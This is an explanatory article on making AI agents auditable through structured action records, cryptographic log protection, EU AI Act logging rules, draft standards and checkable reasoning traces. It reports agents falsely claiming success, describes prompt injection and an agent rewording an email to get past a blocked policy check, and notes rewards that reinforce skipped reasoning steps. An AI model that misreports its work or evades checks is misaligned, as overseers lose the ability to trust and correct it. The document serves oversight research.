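# Building auditability into AI systems: structured reasoning logs, signed decision records and adversarial tests

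## What an audit of an AI system needs, and what prompting and training leave out

An audit is an independent, evidence-based check of whether an organisation or system met a standard set beforehand. Auditors have long examined company accounts, and they now also examine software that makes decisions about people. ProPublica, an American news organisation, audited COMPAS, a program that the US justice system used to predict which defendants would reoffend, and found a systematic bias against defendants of colour. A system is auditable if it can undergo such a check. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which means that information about a system's design and data is available, and from explainability, which means that people can follow how the system reaches its decisions. A system can do poorly on both and still be auditable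 if its makers kept documentation, traceable data and logs that outsiders can access.

Much of the recent work concerns agents. A large language model (from here on, a model) is a program trained on large amounts of text, and by itself it can only produce more text. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending email, running code or changing a database. The harness is the software that runs the agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the record of the run. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system, and it normally holds the records.

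Some researchers and engineers propose making agents checkable by design, with structured records of what an agent did and why, cryptographic protection for those records, and adversarial tests, which are planned attempts to make a system fail. Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers part of this by requiring that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically, a duty that applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

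### A disputed email

Suppose a firm's agent looks up customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it to someone outside the firm on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email contained a customer's data. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from a similar case and ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that nobody could answer these questions with confidence for most agents now in use. The logs often leave out retries, approvals and handovers between agents, and little stops anyone from altering them afterwards.

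They distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

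"Responsibility" here refers only to the component, or the chain of people and components, that brought the action about. Zhao and colleagues state that a verdict drawn from records does not establish what a person intended or who is legally liable.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of a successful audit as a verdict with five entries,

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

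where $s$ is the action in dispute, $c$ the context in which it took place, $\nu$ the finding on policy (comply or violate), $r$ the responsible component or chain, and $\sigma$ the protection on the record that supports all the rest. Each entry depends on a different property of the system. They call these properties the five dimensions of auditability.

The auditor needs action recoverability to fill in $s$. If the log shows a query to the customer database but omits the query text and the rows returned, the auditor knows that a lookup took place but not whose data the agent saw. Two measures distinguish missing actions from incomplete records. The action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that are present in its record, averaged over the recorded actions. A harness that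 logs only the name of every tool scores perfectly on coverage and close to zero on fidelity.

Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes the phases of a run as well as its individual steps. In the email case, the log might contain the database query and the sent email but omit that the agent first tried to send a different version, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the second attempt. Without those phases, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the check. Nian and colleagues measure the share of phases that the record includes and, separately, how much activity the missing phases contained, because a record that includes nine of ten phases may lack one step or a thousand. They leave open the problem that, when a record has no approval phase, it may be impossible to tell whether nobody approved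 the action or the approval went unrecorded.

Policy checkability means that someone can determine mechanically, from the record, whether the agent complied with a rule. Suppose a person must approve each email before it goes out. If no entry in the record has a field for approvals, nobody can tell whether the agent kept the rule, and the finding is "undecidable", a third value alongside compliant and noncompliant. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is absent from every step that could have supplied it, the rule stays undecidable however many other events the harness logs.

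The proposition covers only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. The natural rule in the email case, that the agent should disclose nothing that could identify a customer, depends on what the text means, and Nian and colleagues list rules of that sort as an open problem. The firm would need a structural substitute, such as a ban on outside network calls after the agent has read a certain class of data, unless a sanitising step comes in between. An agent could obey this substitute rule and still reveal the customer's identity.

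An auditor cannot attribute responsibility for an action if the log records only the last step. Suppose one agent hands a task to another, which picks a third-party skill (a package of instructions or code that an agent can load while it runs), and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log holds only the call to the service, the auditor can tell which agent made it, but not who started the task or that the agent chose the skill on the fly. The main measure of attribution is the share of actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain back to the person or system that started it.

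Evidence integrity concerns whether anyone has changed the record since the harness wrote it. An ordinary database table doesn't protect a log, because an administrator can edit a row and leave no trace. The remedies use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the public key can check. Nian and colleagues grade records on four levels: no protection, logs that accept only additions, logs in which hashes link the entries, and signed logs. The other dimensions all depend on this one, because a full and detailed record is worth little if someone could have rewritten it.

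Nian and colleagues list five properties because each can fail while the others seem to hold. They argue that any candidate for a sixth either reduces to one of the five, as timeliness does to policy checkability, or limits how evidence is collected, as privacy does, but they acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the list is complete. They define a run as auditable only relative to a set of rules, a record and a set of minimum scores that each deployment chooses. They give no empirical guidance on where to set those minimums, and they have not carried out an audit of a deployed system from complaint to verdict.

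### Whom an auditor may have to distrust

A log can satisfy one auditor and be useless to another, because they may trust different people. Zhao and colleagues judge a record's trustworthiness by its author and by which parties were able to alter it. In the email case, there are at least four parties to worry about.

- The model may give a false account of its own work. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) collects 31 uncontested cases in which agents or models reported success although the result was broken, partial, made up or harmful. An agent's statement that it removed the customer's details before sending is therefore a claim that still needs support from elsewhere.
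- The harness may leave things out or write things that never happened, through a fault as easily as through malice. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness is the only writer of the record. If the harness computes a hash or signature over its own record, this shows that the record has not changed since, and leaves open whether it was true to begin with.
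- The operator holds the logs and may have reason to rewrite them. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, observe that ordinary monitoring tools assume a single cooperative party that both produces the data and reads it. That suits an engineer who is looking for a bug. It suits a customer with a complaint much less well, and it breaks down when two organisations each accuse the other's agent. Verma and colleagues report a similar difficulty with internal audits, which outsiders tend not to regard as credible, partly because organisations seldom share the results.
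- An intruder who takes over the machine can edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different versions of the log to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues draw a firm line at the moment of the break-in. A good design can expose tampering with what the log held before that moment, but it cannot guarantee the truth of anything that the machine writes afterwards.

Each mechanism in this field protects against some of these parties but not others. For example, a signature gives no protection against a dishonest operator who holds the signing key.

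### What prompts and training change

An operator worried about improper emails can use the prompt, the text that the harness gives the model to work from, to tell the agent never to send customer data outside the firm. The developer can also train the model to behave better, for instance by RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which moves a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Both of these familiar remedies change how likely the agent is to send an improper email, but neither produces evidence about any particular email. A stored copy of the prompt shows that the operator gave the instruction, which may help in a dispute, but it does not show that the agent followed it.

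*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point in terms of probability. Training lowers the prior probability of bad behaviour but does not check any single run against evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training cuts improper disclosures from one email in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, and that the firm's agents send a million emails a year. The firm should then expect about ten improper emails a year instead of a thousand. If a recipient complains about an email, the low average rate does not show whether that email is one of the ten, and the complaint is itself a reason to suspect that it is.

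Nian and colleagues argue that failures also come from the deployment, where tools behave unexpectedly, outside services change, someone updates a skill or carelessly approves an action, and several agents interact. Training the model does not control these events. The researchers cite work that some of them co-wrote on why training a model to refuse harmful requests transfers poorly to agents. The harm often lies in an action using authority that the user did not grant, and the text the model sees does not show this mismatch. They conclude that even a perfectly aligned model would be unauditable inside a badly instrumented system.

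*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* goes further and treats safety as a matter of runtime infrastructure, to be judged on the run and its checkable evidence. It argues partly that the field has its priorities wrong. Only two of twelve public agent systems document anything like a gate at which an agent has to submit evidence, and a rough count based on the titles of 28,560 papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025 suggests that there were eight to twelve times as many papers on alignment during training as on harnesses. The count measures attention but cannot show that it was misplaced, since reducing the number of failures may be the harder and more valuable job.

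A more basic objection is that none of this would have kept the customer's data inside the firm. A record doesn't prevent anything by itself, and the customer would presumably have preferred that the agent behave better, even if its actions were less well documented.

Nian and colleagues answer a version of this objection, that blocking bad actions as they occur matters more than examining them later. They agree that blocking matters a great deal, but argue that a component that intercepts actions can also record its decisions and the reasons for them, and that the actions it allows still need a trace. This seems right, though in such a system the blocking prevents the harm. A log alone reduces harm only indirectly, if the operator reads it and fixes the fault, or if people take more care because they expect an audit. Nian and colleagues measure neither effect.

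Keeping records also creates a privacy risk. A log that could settle the email dispute would have to include the message's recipient and content, which puts a second copy of the customer's data where more people may read it. Storing a hash of the message instead of its content would reduce the exposure, and would be enough to confirm the text if the recipient still had it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the tension with data minimisation rules such as those in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but do not resolve it.

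The case for design over prompting and training holds only for establishing what happened. An operator needs training and instructions to make improper emails rare, and records to deal with the ones that occur anyway. The two approaches also overlap, because a developer can train a model to write something checkable. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) has a model state a plan before it answers, in which it identifies any threat in the request and commits to refusing or helping. A program can then compare the plan with the answer. Training that rewards only the final answer cannot distinguish a model that refused for the right reason from one that refuses anything that looks risky. However, comparing the plan with the answer cannot establish whether the plan reflects what actually drove the answer.

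### Who makes these proposals

Most of the detailed proposals come from academic groups. Nian and colleagues, who include Yue Zhao, first author on the paper on auditable claims, work mainly at the University of Southern California. Bindschaedler and colleagues are at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the Vienna University of Economics and Business. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), from Brown University, proposes a tamper-evident ledger that links technical events, such as training runs and deployments, to the human approvals and waivers for them. The ledger would help an auditor find out who authorised a model's release. Nian and colleagues object that it covers the life of a model rather than the run of an agent, so it would leave out the tool calls and retries behind a disputed email.

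Independent writers on internet forums make similar proposals, usually with much less evidence. One example, *What if AI agents weren't black boxes*, suggests that an ordinary program should keep control and consult a model only at fixed decision points, such as whether an email is professional enough to send. The program would store the prompt, the answer and the stated reason each time. The author calls alignment essential but says it doesn't establish what actually happened when a system acted. LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, automatically rejected the post under its rule against text produced with heavy use of language models. The author claims to have a working system but gives no test results.

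G-CCACS, short for Generalized Comprehensible Configurable Adaptive Cognitive Structure, is the most ambitious of the forum designs. Its architecture for an AI system would include immutable logs, ethical rules, a procedure for escalating hard cases to people, and numerical scores for how reliable the system's beliefs are and how far its environment has drifted. Its author describes it as a conceptual blueprint that has yet to be implemented or empirically validated, and has since called the full manuscript naive and amateur. The author now thinks such technical designs miss the main problem, which is that institutions have strong incentives not to adopt them. Because G-CCACS can't be tested until someone implements it, it is evidence only that people want such a system.

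### How far public agent code is from this

Nian and colleagues used a scan of six well-known open-source projects to assess whether existing agents are close to auditable: OpenHands, SWE-agent, CodeAct, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and Generative Agents. The scan produced 617 security findings, rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tool misuse, meaning that a tool accepts whatever the model writes without checking it, so an attacker who can influence the model's text may be able to run commands or extract data.

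*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that reads source code and configuration files without running them. It marks data that may come from users or the model, then traces those data within a function to see whether they reach a dangerous operation, such as executing a command. On a test set with 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms.

Nian and colleagues call the result a lower bound, but they did not measure auditability. They reason that security is a prerequisite for it, because a tool with unchecked inputs cannot yield trustworthy records of its actions, and agents that do not authenticate one another cannot support a chain of responsibility. On this reasoning, projects that fail these simpler requirements are unlikely to meet the more demanding ones, so the real shortfall in auditability should be at least as large as the scan suggests. The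 inference is plausible but looser than the word "prerequisite" implies, since a recorder outside the agent could log an injected command accurately.

The number of real weaknesses could be well below 617. *AgentLens* (2026) cautions that static analysis, the method this scanner uses, can find flaws that nobody may be able to trigger when the program runs. Nian and colleagues report that a later version of the scanner produced 680 raw findings on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and that automated triage classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins on purpose. If the six projects resembled OpenClaw, about 60 of the 617 findings would remain after triage. If they resembled the test set, where roughly 87% of the scanner's reports were correct, about 540 would be correct. The projects are also all open-source, several of them research code,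 and three of the people behind *Auditable Agents* built the scanner. Commercial agents may keep better or worse internal records, but a scan of public code cannot show which.

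## What the record of an agent's actions must contain

The engineer who chooses the fields of an agent's log largely decides which questions an auditor can answer later. The log's schema is the list of fields that each entry must have, and an action record is an entry that follows the schema.

### Eight fields for one email

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a schema of eight fields. Their Agent Flight Recorder, a Python prototype of about 1,500 lines, intercepts an agent's tool calls and writes one entry for each. The table shows an example entry for the disputed email, with invented details. A guardrail is a check that runs on an action before the harness carries it out, and a wrapper is the code that connects the harness to a tool.

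| Field | What it holds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Send an email to j.ortiz@partner.example with a sales summary and no attachment |
| Policy evaluation | The guardrails that ran, their verdicts (allow, deny or escalate) and the policy version | Rule "external mail", version 7: escalate to a person |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what the approval prompt showed | M. Lind, 10:02:11; the prompt showed the recipient and the text |
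| Execution | The exact call that the harness dispatched | Same recipient and text, with the file customers.csv attached |
| Effects | The return value, change, response or error that followed | The mail server accepted the message as number 88123 |
| Context provenance | The sources and earlier tool outputs that the agent used, with hashes of the sources, and the environment | Sales figures (hash 9c1e…), customer lookup (hash 41d7…), production system |
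| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent version, the tool wrappers and any skills | Agent b20f…, mail wrapper 7ae3…, summary skill 05c9… |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that asked, the matching entry in its log, and the authority it passed on | Scheduling agent, entry e67b…, "send summaries to listed partners" |

Together, the fields narrow down what went wrong. The model proposed and M. Lind approved an email with no attachment, but the harness dispatched one with a customer file. Something added the file after the approval, and the hash of the mail wrapper identifies which version of that code an engineer needs to examine. A log with the single entry "email sent with customers.csv" would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the model, the approver or the tool was at fault.

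The intent field holds only the tool name and its arguments. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning, which varies between providers and may be confidential. The effects field holds what came back from outside the agent, such as a return value or an error. It excludes the agent's own description of the outcome, which is a sensible precaution against false reports of success.

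If the approval field holds only text, the harness could fill it in without anyone having approved the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend that real deployments store a signature or token that ties the approver to the particular action.

Context provenance is recorded mainly to help investigate prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a document it will read. Once an investigator finds the document, they can use its hash to find every entry that lists it. But the field records only what the agent had read, not which source influenced the action. In the example, the agent had read both sales figures and customer records, and the entry doesn't show whether the customer records affected the text of the email. Nian and colleagues similarly complain that ordinary traces show what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer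 the dependencies.

The extra fields add little overhead. On synthetic runs of 10,000 events, an entry took 476 bytes, against 272 for a plain log in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The median time to write an entry fell from about 20 microseconds to 6, probably because the prototype also switched to a compact binary encoding. Bindschaedler and colleagues then replayed five real runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, 38 events in all. Those runs contained shell commands, file edits and file reads but no approvals or delegations. Their tests therefore used only synthetic data for the approval and delegation fields, which are two of the most likely to matter in a dispute over responsibility.

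### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues also give a formal version of their result that a missing field can make a rule undecidable. For a step $s$ of a run, let $\hat F(s;\mathcal L)$ be the set of fields about that step that an auditor can recover from the record $\mathcal L$. A rule $\pi$ has a set $F_\pi$ of fields that an auditor needs in order to decide it. It also has a set $S_\pi$ of steps whose entries could supply those fields, such as an email and the approval that came before it. If $S_\pi$ is not empty, and there is a field $f \in F_\pi$ such that

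$$f \notin \hat F(s;\mathcal L) \quad \text{for every } s \in S_\pi,$$

then $\pi(\mathcal L) = \bot$, where $\bot$ means "undecidable". The proof takes one step. To decide the rule, an auditor must find every field in $F_\pi$ somewhere in the relevant entries, and $f$ is in none of them.

Suppose a firm allows its agent to email only addresses on an approved list, and the log holds 10,000 sent emails. Each entry gives the time, agent, subject line and delivery status, but not the recipient. An auditor can count the emails and find the busiest hour, but can't tell whether any went to an unapproved address. Having a million entries or signing each one wouldn't help. If the firm adds a recipient field today, it can check future emails but not the old ones, because no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace in the surviving record.

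A different entry may still contain the recipient's address. If the approval entry includes the prompt that M. Lind saw, and the prompt showed the address, the auditor can find it there. This is why the condition refers to every step that could supply the field, and why some overlap between a schema's fields is useful.

Nian and colleagues describe the result as consequential but not deep, which seems fair. It applies only when a field is missing from every entry. If one of the 10,000 entries included its recipient, the result would no longer apply, yet the auditor would know nothing more about the other 9,999 emails.

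The result also depends on someone having listed the required fields correctly. An auditor can sometimes confirm that a firm kept a rule without a field that seems required. Suppose the rule is that a person must approve every email to an outside address. If the log omits recipients, the auditor cannot tell which emails went outside, but can still confirm that the firm kept the rule if the log shows an approval for every email the agent sent. An auditor who finds a field missing should therefore check whether the agent kept a stricter rule that does not depend on it.

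Nian and colleagues define the structural policy decidability rate as the share of a set of rules that an auditor can decide from the record. Suppose the firm has three rules: the agent emails only approved addresses, a person approves every email, and the agent sends at most fifty emails an hour. If the log records times and approvals but not recipients, an auditor can decide only the last two rules, so the rate is two thirds. Every rule counts equally, so an operator could raise the rate by adding rules that are easy to check.

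### Measuring coverage and fidelity

The action coverage rate and record fidelity describe the record without reference to any particular rule. Let $\mathcal S_{rel}$ be the policy-relevant steps of a run, meaning the tool calls, file operations, approvals and other actions that matter in a given deployment. The action coverage rate counts a step as covered if the record contains anything at all about it:

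$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in \mathcal S_{rel} : \hat F(s;\mathcal L) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|\mathcal S_{rel}|}.$$

Let $\mathcal S_{cov}$ be the steps that this numerator counts, and let $F_{obs}(s)$ be the smallest set of fields from which someone could reconstruct what step $s$ did. Record fidelity is then

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat F(s;\mathcal L)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}.$$

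Suppose the email run had five relevant steps: a customer lookup, a query to an outside service, a first email that a guardrail blocked, an approval, and the email that went out. The log has entries for the lookup, the query and the final email, so its coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. Suppose reconstructing any step takes four fields: the tool, the arguments, the result and the caller. The lookup entry has two of them, the query entry has all four, and the email entry has three because it lacks the arguments. Fidelity is the average of 0.5, 1 and 0.75, which is 0.75.

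If the harness starts logging the approval but records only one of its four fields, coverage rises to 0.8 and fidelity falls to about 0.63. Fidelity drops even though the record has become more informative, so it makes little sense to quote either figure alone. An operator who reported only fidelity could raise it by no longer logging the actions that the harness logs badly.

A log can also have a high average fidelity and still lack the information needed to check a rule. For example, a log of 1,000 actions with ten required fields each might be complete except for the recipients of twenty emails. Its fidelity would be 0.998, but the rule about approved addresses would still be undecidable. The decidability rate would reveal this gap only if the rule was on the list.

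An auditor cannot calculate coverage from the log alone, because the denominator includes steps that may be missing from the log. The auditor needs a separate count of steps, either from a test run with known actions or from a log that someone else kept. Nian and colleagues report no measurements of either score for a deployed agent.

### Searching structured records

Structured fields should also make it easier to find the relevant entries after an incident. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting failures in three synthetic scenarios and running queries on five versions of the log, from plain JSON to the full system. They measured precision (the share of returned entries that were correct) and recall (the share of correct entries that the query returned).

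The most detailed scenario, a prompt injection, had five queries. One was for the guardrail check on a destructive command. A text search of the plain log for "policy_eval" or "guardrail" returned 79 entries, of which one was correct (precision 0.013). A lookup of the particular rule in the structured log's policy field returned only the correct entry (precision 1.0).

Another query was meant to find whether the destructive action came from a delegated request. The text search for "delegation" matched all 13 delegation entries in the log, for a precision of 0.077. The structured query followed the pointer from the action to the request behind it. The text search could not reconstruct the causal chain at all. Structured lookups had perfect precision and recall on all five queries.

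The differences were smaller in the other scenarios. In one, an agent acted on the wrong environment, and a text search for "staging" returned two entries, one of them correct. In another, two organisations were in dispute, and every version of the log, including the plain one, held enough information to resolve the question. The full system's only advantage there was that a neutral outsider could verify the record.

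These results are weak evidence about real investigations. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the failures, wrote the queries themselves, and compared their system with plain JSON logs instead of a mature audit product, and that their results may partly reflect the query software. The search terms were also very broad. If the plain log recorded the name of the rule, an engineer who knew that name could have searched for it directly. Even with the broad search, the correct entry was among 79 that a person could read in about an hour, though a longer run would leave more to read.

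Every version with the schema achieved perfect scores, including the one with no cryptographic protection, so the benefit came from the fields themselves.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs, and they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to automatically log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

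The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed these duties. Zhao and colleagues report that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. The firm's email agent would probably not be subject to these duties, but the same software would be if the firm used it to sift job applications.

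For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, Article 12 requires logs to include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for other systems. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a logging format, has a table that presents this list as if it applied to high-risk systems in general and matches the "reference database" to the agent's name and version number. The table is therefore not a reliable guide to what the law requires.

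*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) lists tamper-evident storage among the requirements of Article 12. Bindschaedler and colleagues read the article as requiring automatic recording but not cryptographic protection, and the article's wording supports that reading. A provider could apparently comply with a log that its own administrators can edit.

### Standards still in draft

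Article 12 is so general that the detail has to come from technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logged events, for use with a risk management system. The European standards bodies are preparing to adopt it, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

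The other is prEN 18229-1, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act itself. If the European Commission recognises it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, the draft's topics include how to implement logging, which events deployers need for monitoring, special provisions for remote biometric identification, and the use of risk management to identify the events a system should log. The last of these suggests that two providers with similar agents could assess the risks differently and end up with different logs, both of them compliant.

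The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts several drafts on agent logs. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless it is updated. A file name that begins with "draft-ietf" means a working group has adopted the draft. Other drafts represent only the people who submitted them, and neither kind creates a legal duty.

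The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is a working-group draft about how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. Zhao and colleagues report that it requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends logging those arguments. A firm that logged only the AIMS minimum could not show that its agent had emailed only approved addresses.

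Sharif's format has eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. For a tool call, it requires the tool's name and a single hash of all the parameters, and it forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the record. In the draft's example, a payment agent screens a £500 transfer against sanctions lists and then makes it. The six entries show which tools the agent called and when, but not who received the money.

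An auditor who can rebuild the parameters exactly can use the hash to confirm a copy of an email, but not to list every email sent to a particular address or to check the approved list. Sharif's draft allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate system linked to the log. An auditor could read the recipient there and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it, but the draft does not require operators to keep this second system.

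*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) sets looser requirements. Each receipt must state the kind of action, when it took place and whether it succeeded, and must include a free-form field for details. Naming who acted is optional. Sahu advises operators to fill the details field with identifiers, hashes, counts and decisions instead of message bodies or personal data, because receipts may go to outside auditors and last for years. An operator could therefore include or omit the recipient's address and still conform. Sahu also cites seven other drafts with formats for signed or chained records, so operators who want a common format have no agreed choice.

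Kamimura's framework lists the kinds of information that a decision trail should hold: the system that decided, the inputs, the circumstances and the output. It does not define a record format, and leaves the specific fields to later documents for each industry.

An operator who doesn't want to store addresses can instead log the result of a check, for example "recipient on approved list, version 12: yes". An auditor can then tell whether the agent followed the rule without seeing the address, but has to trust the program that made the check and cannot repeat it.

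All of these documents are still under development. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had reached public enquiry. The table gives later statuses for both, taken from Zhao and colleagues.

| Document | Standing | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standard in preparation | Final draft, at stage 50.20 since 28 August 2026 |
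| prEN 18229-1 | European standard in preparation | "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026 |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft | First working-group version, September 2026 |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual submission to the IETF | First version expired on 29 September 2026 |
| Verifiable AI Provenance Framework | Individual submission to the IETF | Current to 22 January 2027 |
| Agent Action Receipts | Individual submission to the IETF | Current to 17 February 2027 |

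### Which records would settle a claim

A firm could follow any of the IETF drafts and still not know whether its log would support what it tells customers. Zhao and colleagues found that neither Article 12 nor the draft guidance they could read specifies which records would settle a particular claim. They had no access to the text of ISO/IEC 24970 or prEN 18229-1, which may be more specific.

They propose that the firm define the claim before anyone looks at a record. They call a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this standard. "A person approves every external email" is more specific, but it still names no period, policy version or records.

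Zhao and colleagues rewrite the second claim to cover every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Version 3 of the firm's policy required a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before each email went out. Three logs would show whether the firm met this requirement: the agent's own, that of the server that issues permissions, and that of the mail gateway that delivers the messages. The rewritten claim leaves out emails without attachments, so a customer who compares it with the original learns something about what the firm can prove.

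The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". One email that demonstrably broke the policy is enough to contradict the claim, even if half the other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires more evidence, showing that the logs captured every relevant email and that each one complied. A configuration file that requires approval is not enough to support or contradict the claim, because it shows how someone set the agent up, not what the agent sent in March.

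In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's entry for an email names no permission and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The permission server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The auditor should report the email as undecidable rather than as a violation, because the approval may have taken place even though the record doesn't show it. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. Zhao and colleagues constructed these records for teaching, and they have not tested whether auditors who use the method reach better verdicts.

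A firm can prepare in this way only for claims it has thought of. The person who received the disputed email complained that it contained a customer's data, not about approvals in March, and nobody had specified beforehand which records would settle that complaint. Zhao and colleagues advise that an independent log keep only the fields the decision rule needs, which limits how much personal data builds up. The Flight Recorder's schema instead includes full arguments and effects in every entry, which the operator can encrypt until somebody needs them. Neither paper works out how much extra data a firm should keep for disputes it cannot foresee.

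## Making a model write its reasoning in a form that can be checked

The Flight Recorder's intent field holds the email that the model proposed to send, but not why the model chose that recipient. The only text on file that might explain the choice is what the model wrote before it acted. A program can't easily check free prose, because nothing marks where a step was skipped. Several groups therefore produce reasoning records, which set out the reasoning in a fixed format. Checks on such a record apply only to what the model wrote. They don't show whether the record is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

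### Named steps with inputs and outputs

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its reasoning as a series of named steps. They tested it mainly on medical calculations, in which the model reads a note about a patient and calculates a value from a formula or a list of rules in the prompt. Experts who do such work often have to follow a prescribed procedure, and the researchers wanted to detect when a model departs from one.

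Each step looks like a call to a function in Python, a programming language. It has a name from a small vocabulary for the task, along with its inputs and outputs. Here is a simplified trace with invented rules:

```
analyze_input(note) -> ["age over 65: 1 point",
                        "heart rate over 100: 1 point",
                        "recent surgery: 2 points"]
get_data(note, "age") -> "71 years"
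evaluate_rule("age over 65: 1 point", "71 years") -> 1
get_data(note, "recent surgery") -> "hip replacement, two weeks ago"
evaluate_rule("recent surgery: 2 points", "hip replacement") -> 2
sum_rules(1, 2) -> 3
```

The model writes both the calls and their outputs, and no computer runs these lines. This lets a step handle free text, such as a doctor's note, but it also means the score of 2 for recent surgery is only the model's claim.

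To teach the format, Leng and colleagues had two larger commercial models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, write example traces for reasoning puzzles, mathematics and medical calculations. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate the examples. Next, they used reinforcement learning on more problems, with a program that rewarded the model for reaching the correct answer and for keeping to the format.

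A trace can earn that reward even if it leaves out steps. The trace above skips the heart-rate rule, but if the patient's heart rate was normal, the total of 3 is still correct and the trace earns the full reward. Leng and colleagues give their own example of a flawed trace and point out that rewarding only the outcome reinforces the flaw.

The structured format did not lower the model's overall accuracy. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the structured version scored 59.9%, against 59.1% for a version that had the same kind of training but reasoned in ordinary prose. The structured version also scored higher on the rule-based medical questions (43.2% against 38.4%) and the formula questions (83.6% against 75.9%).

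### Counting the rules

An audit here is a short program that checks a trace for a particular flaw. To find skipped rules, it compares the number of rules that `analyze_input` returned with the number of `evaluate_rule` steps that followed. The trace above has three rules and two evaluations, so the audit flags it. The program needs neither medical knowledge nor the right answer.

Leng and colleagues wrote such audits by hand and compared the model's accuracy on traces that failed them with its accuracy on traces that passed. The table shows four of the audits.

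| Task | Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | One evaluation per rule | 14.0% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Rules | Rule scores add up correctly | 20.3% | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Formulas | Result has the right format | 22.0% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Formulas | Arithmetic is exact | 49.0% | 0.84 | 0.83 |

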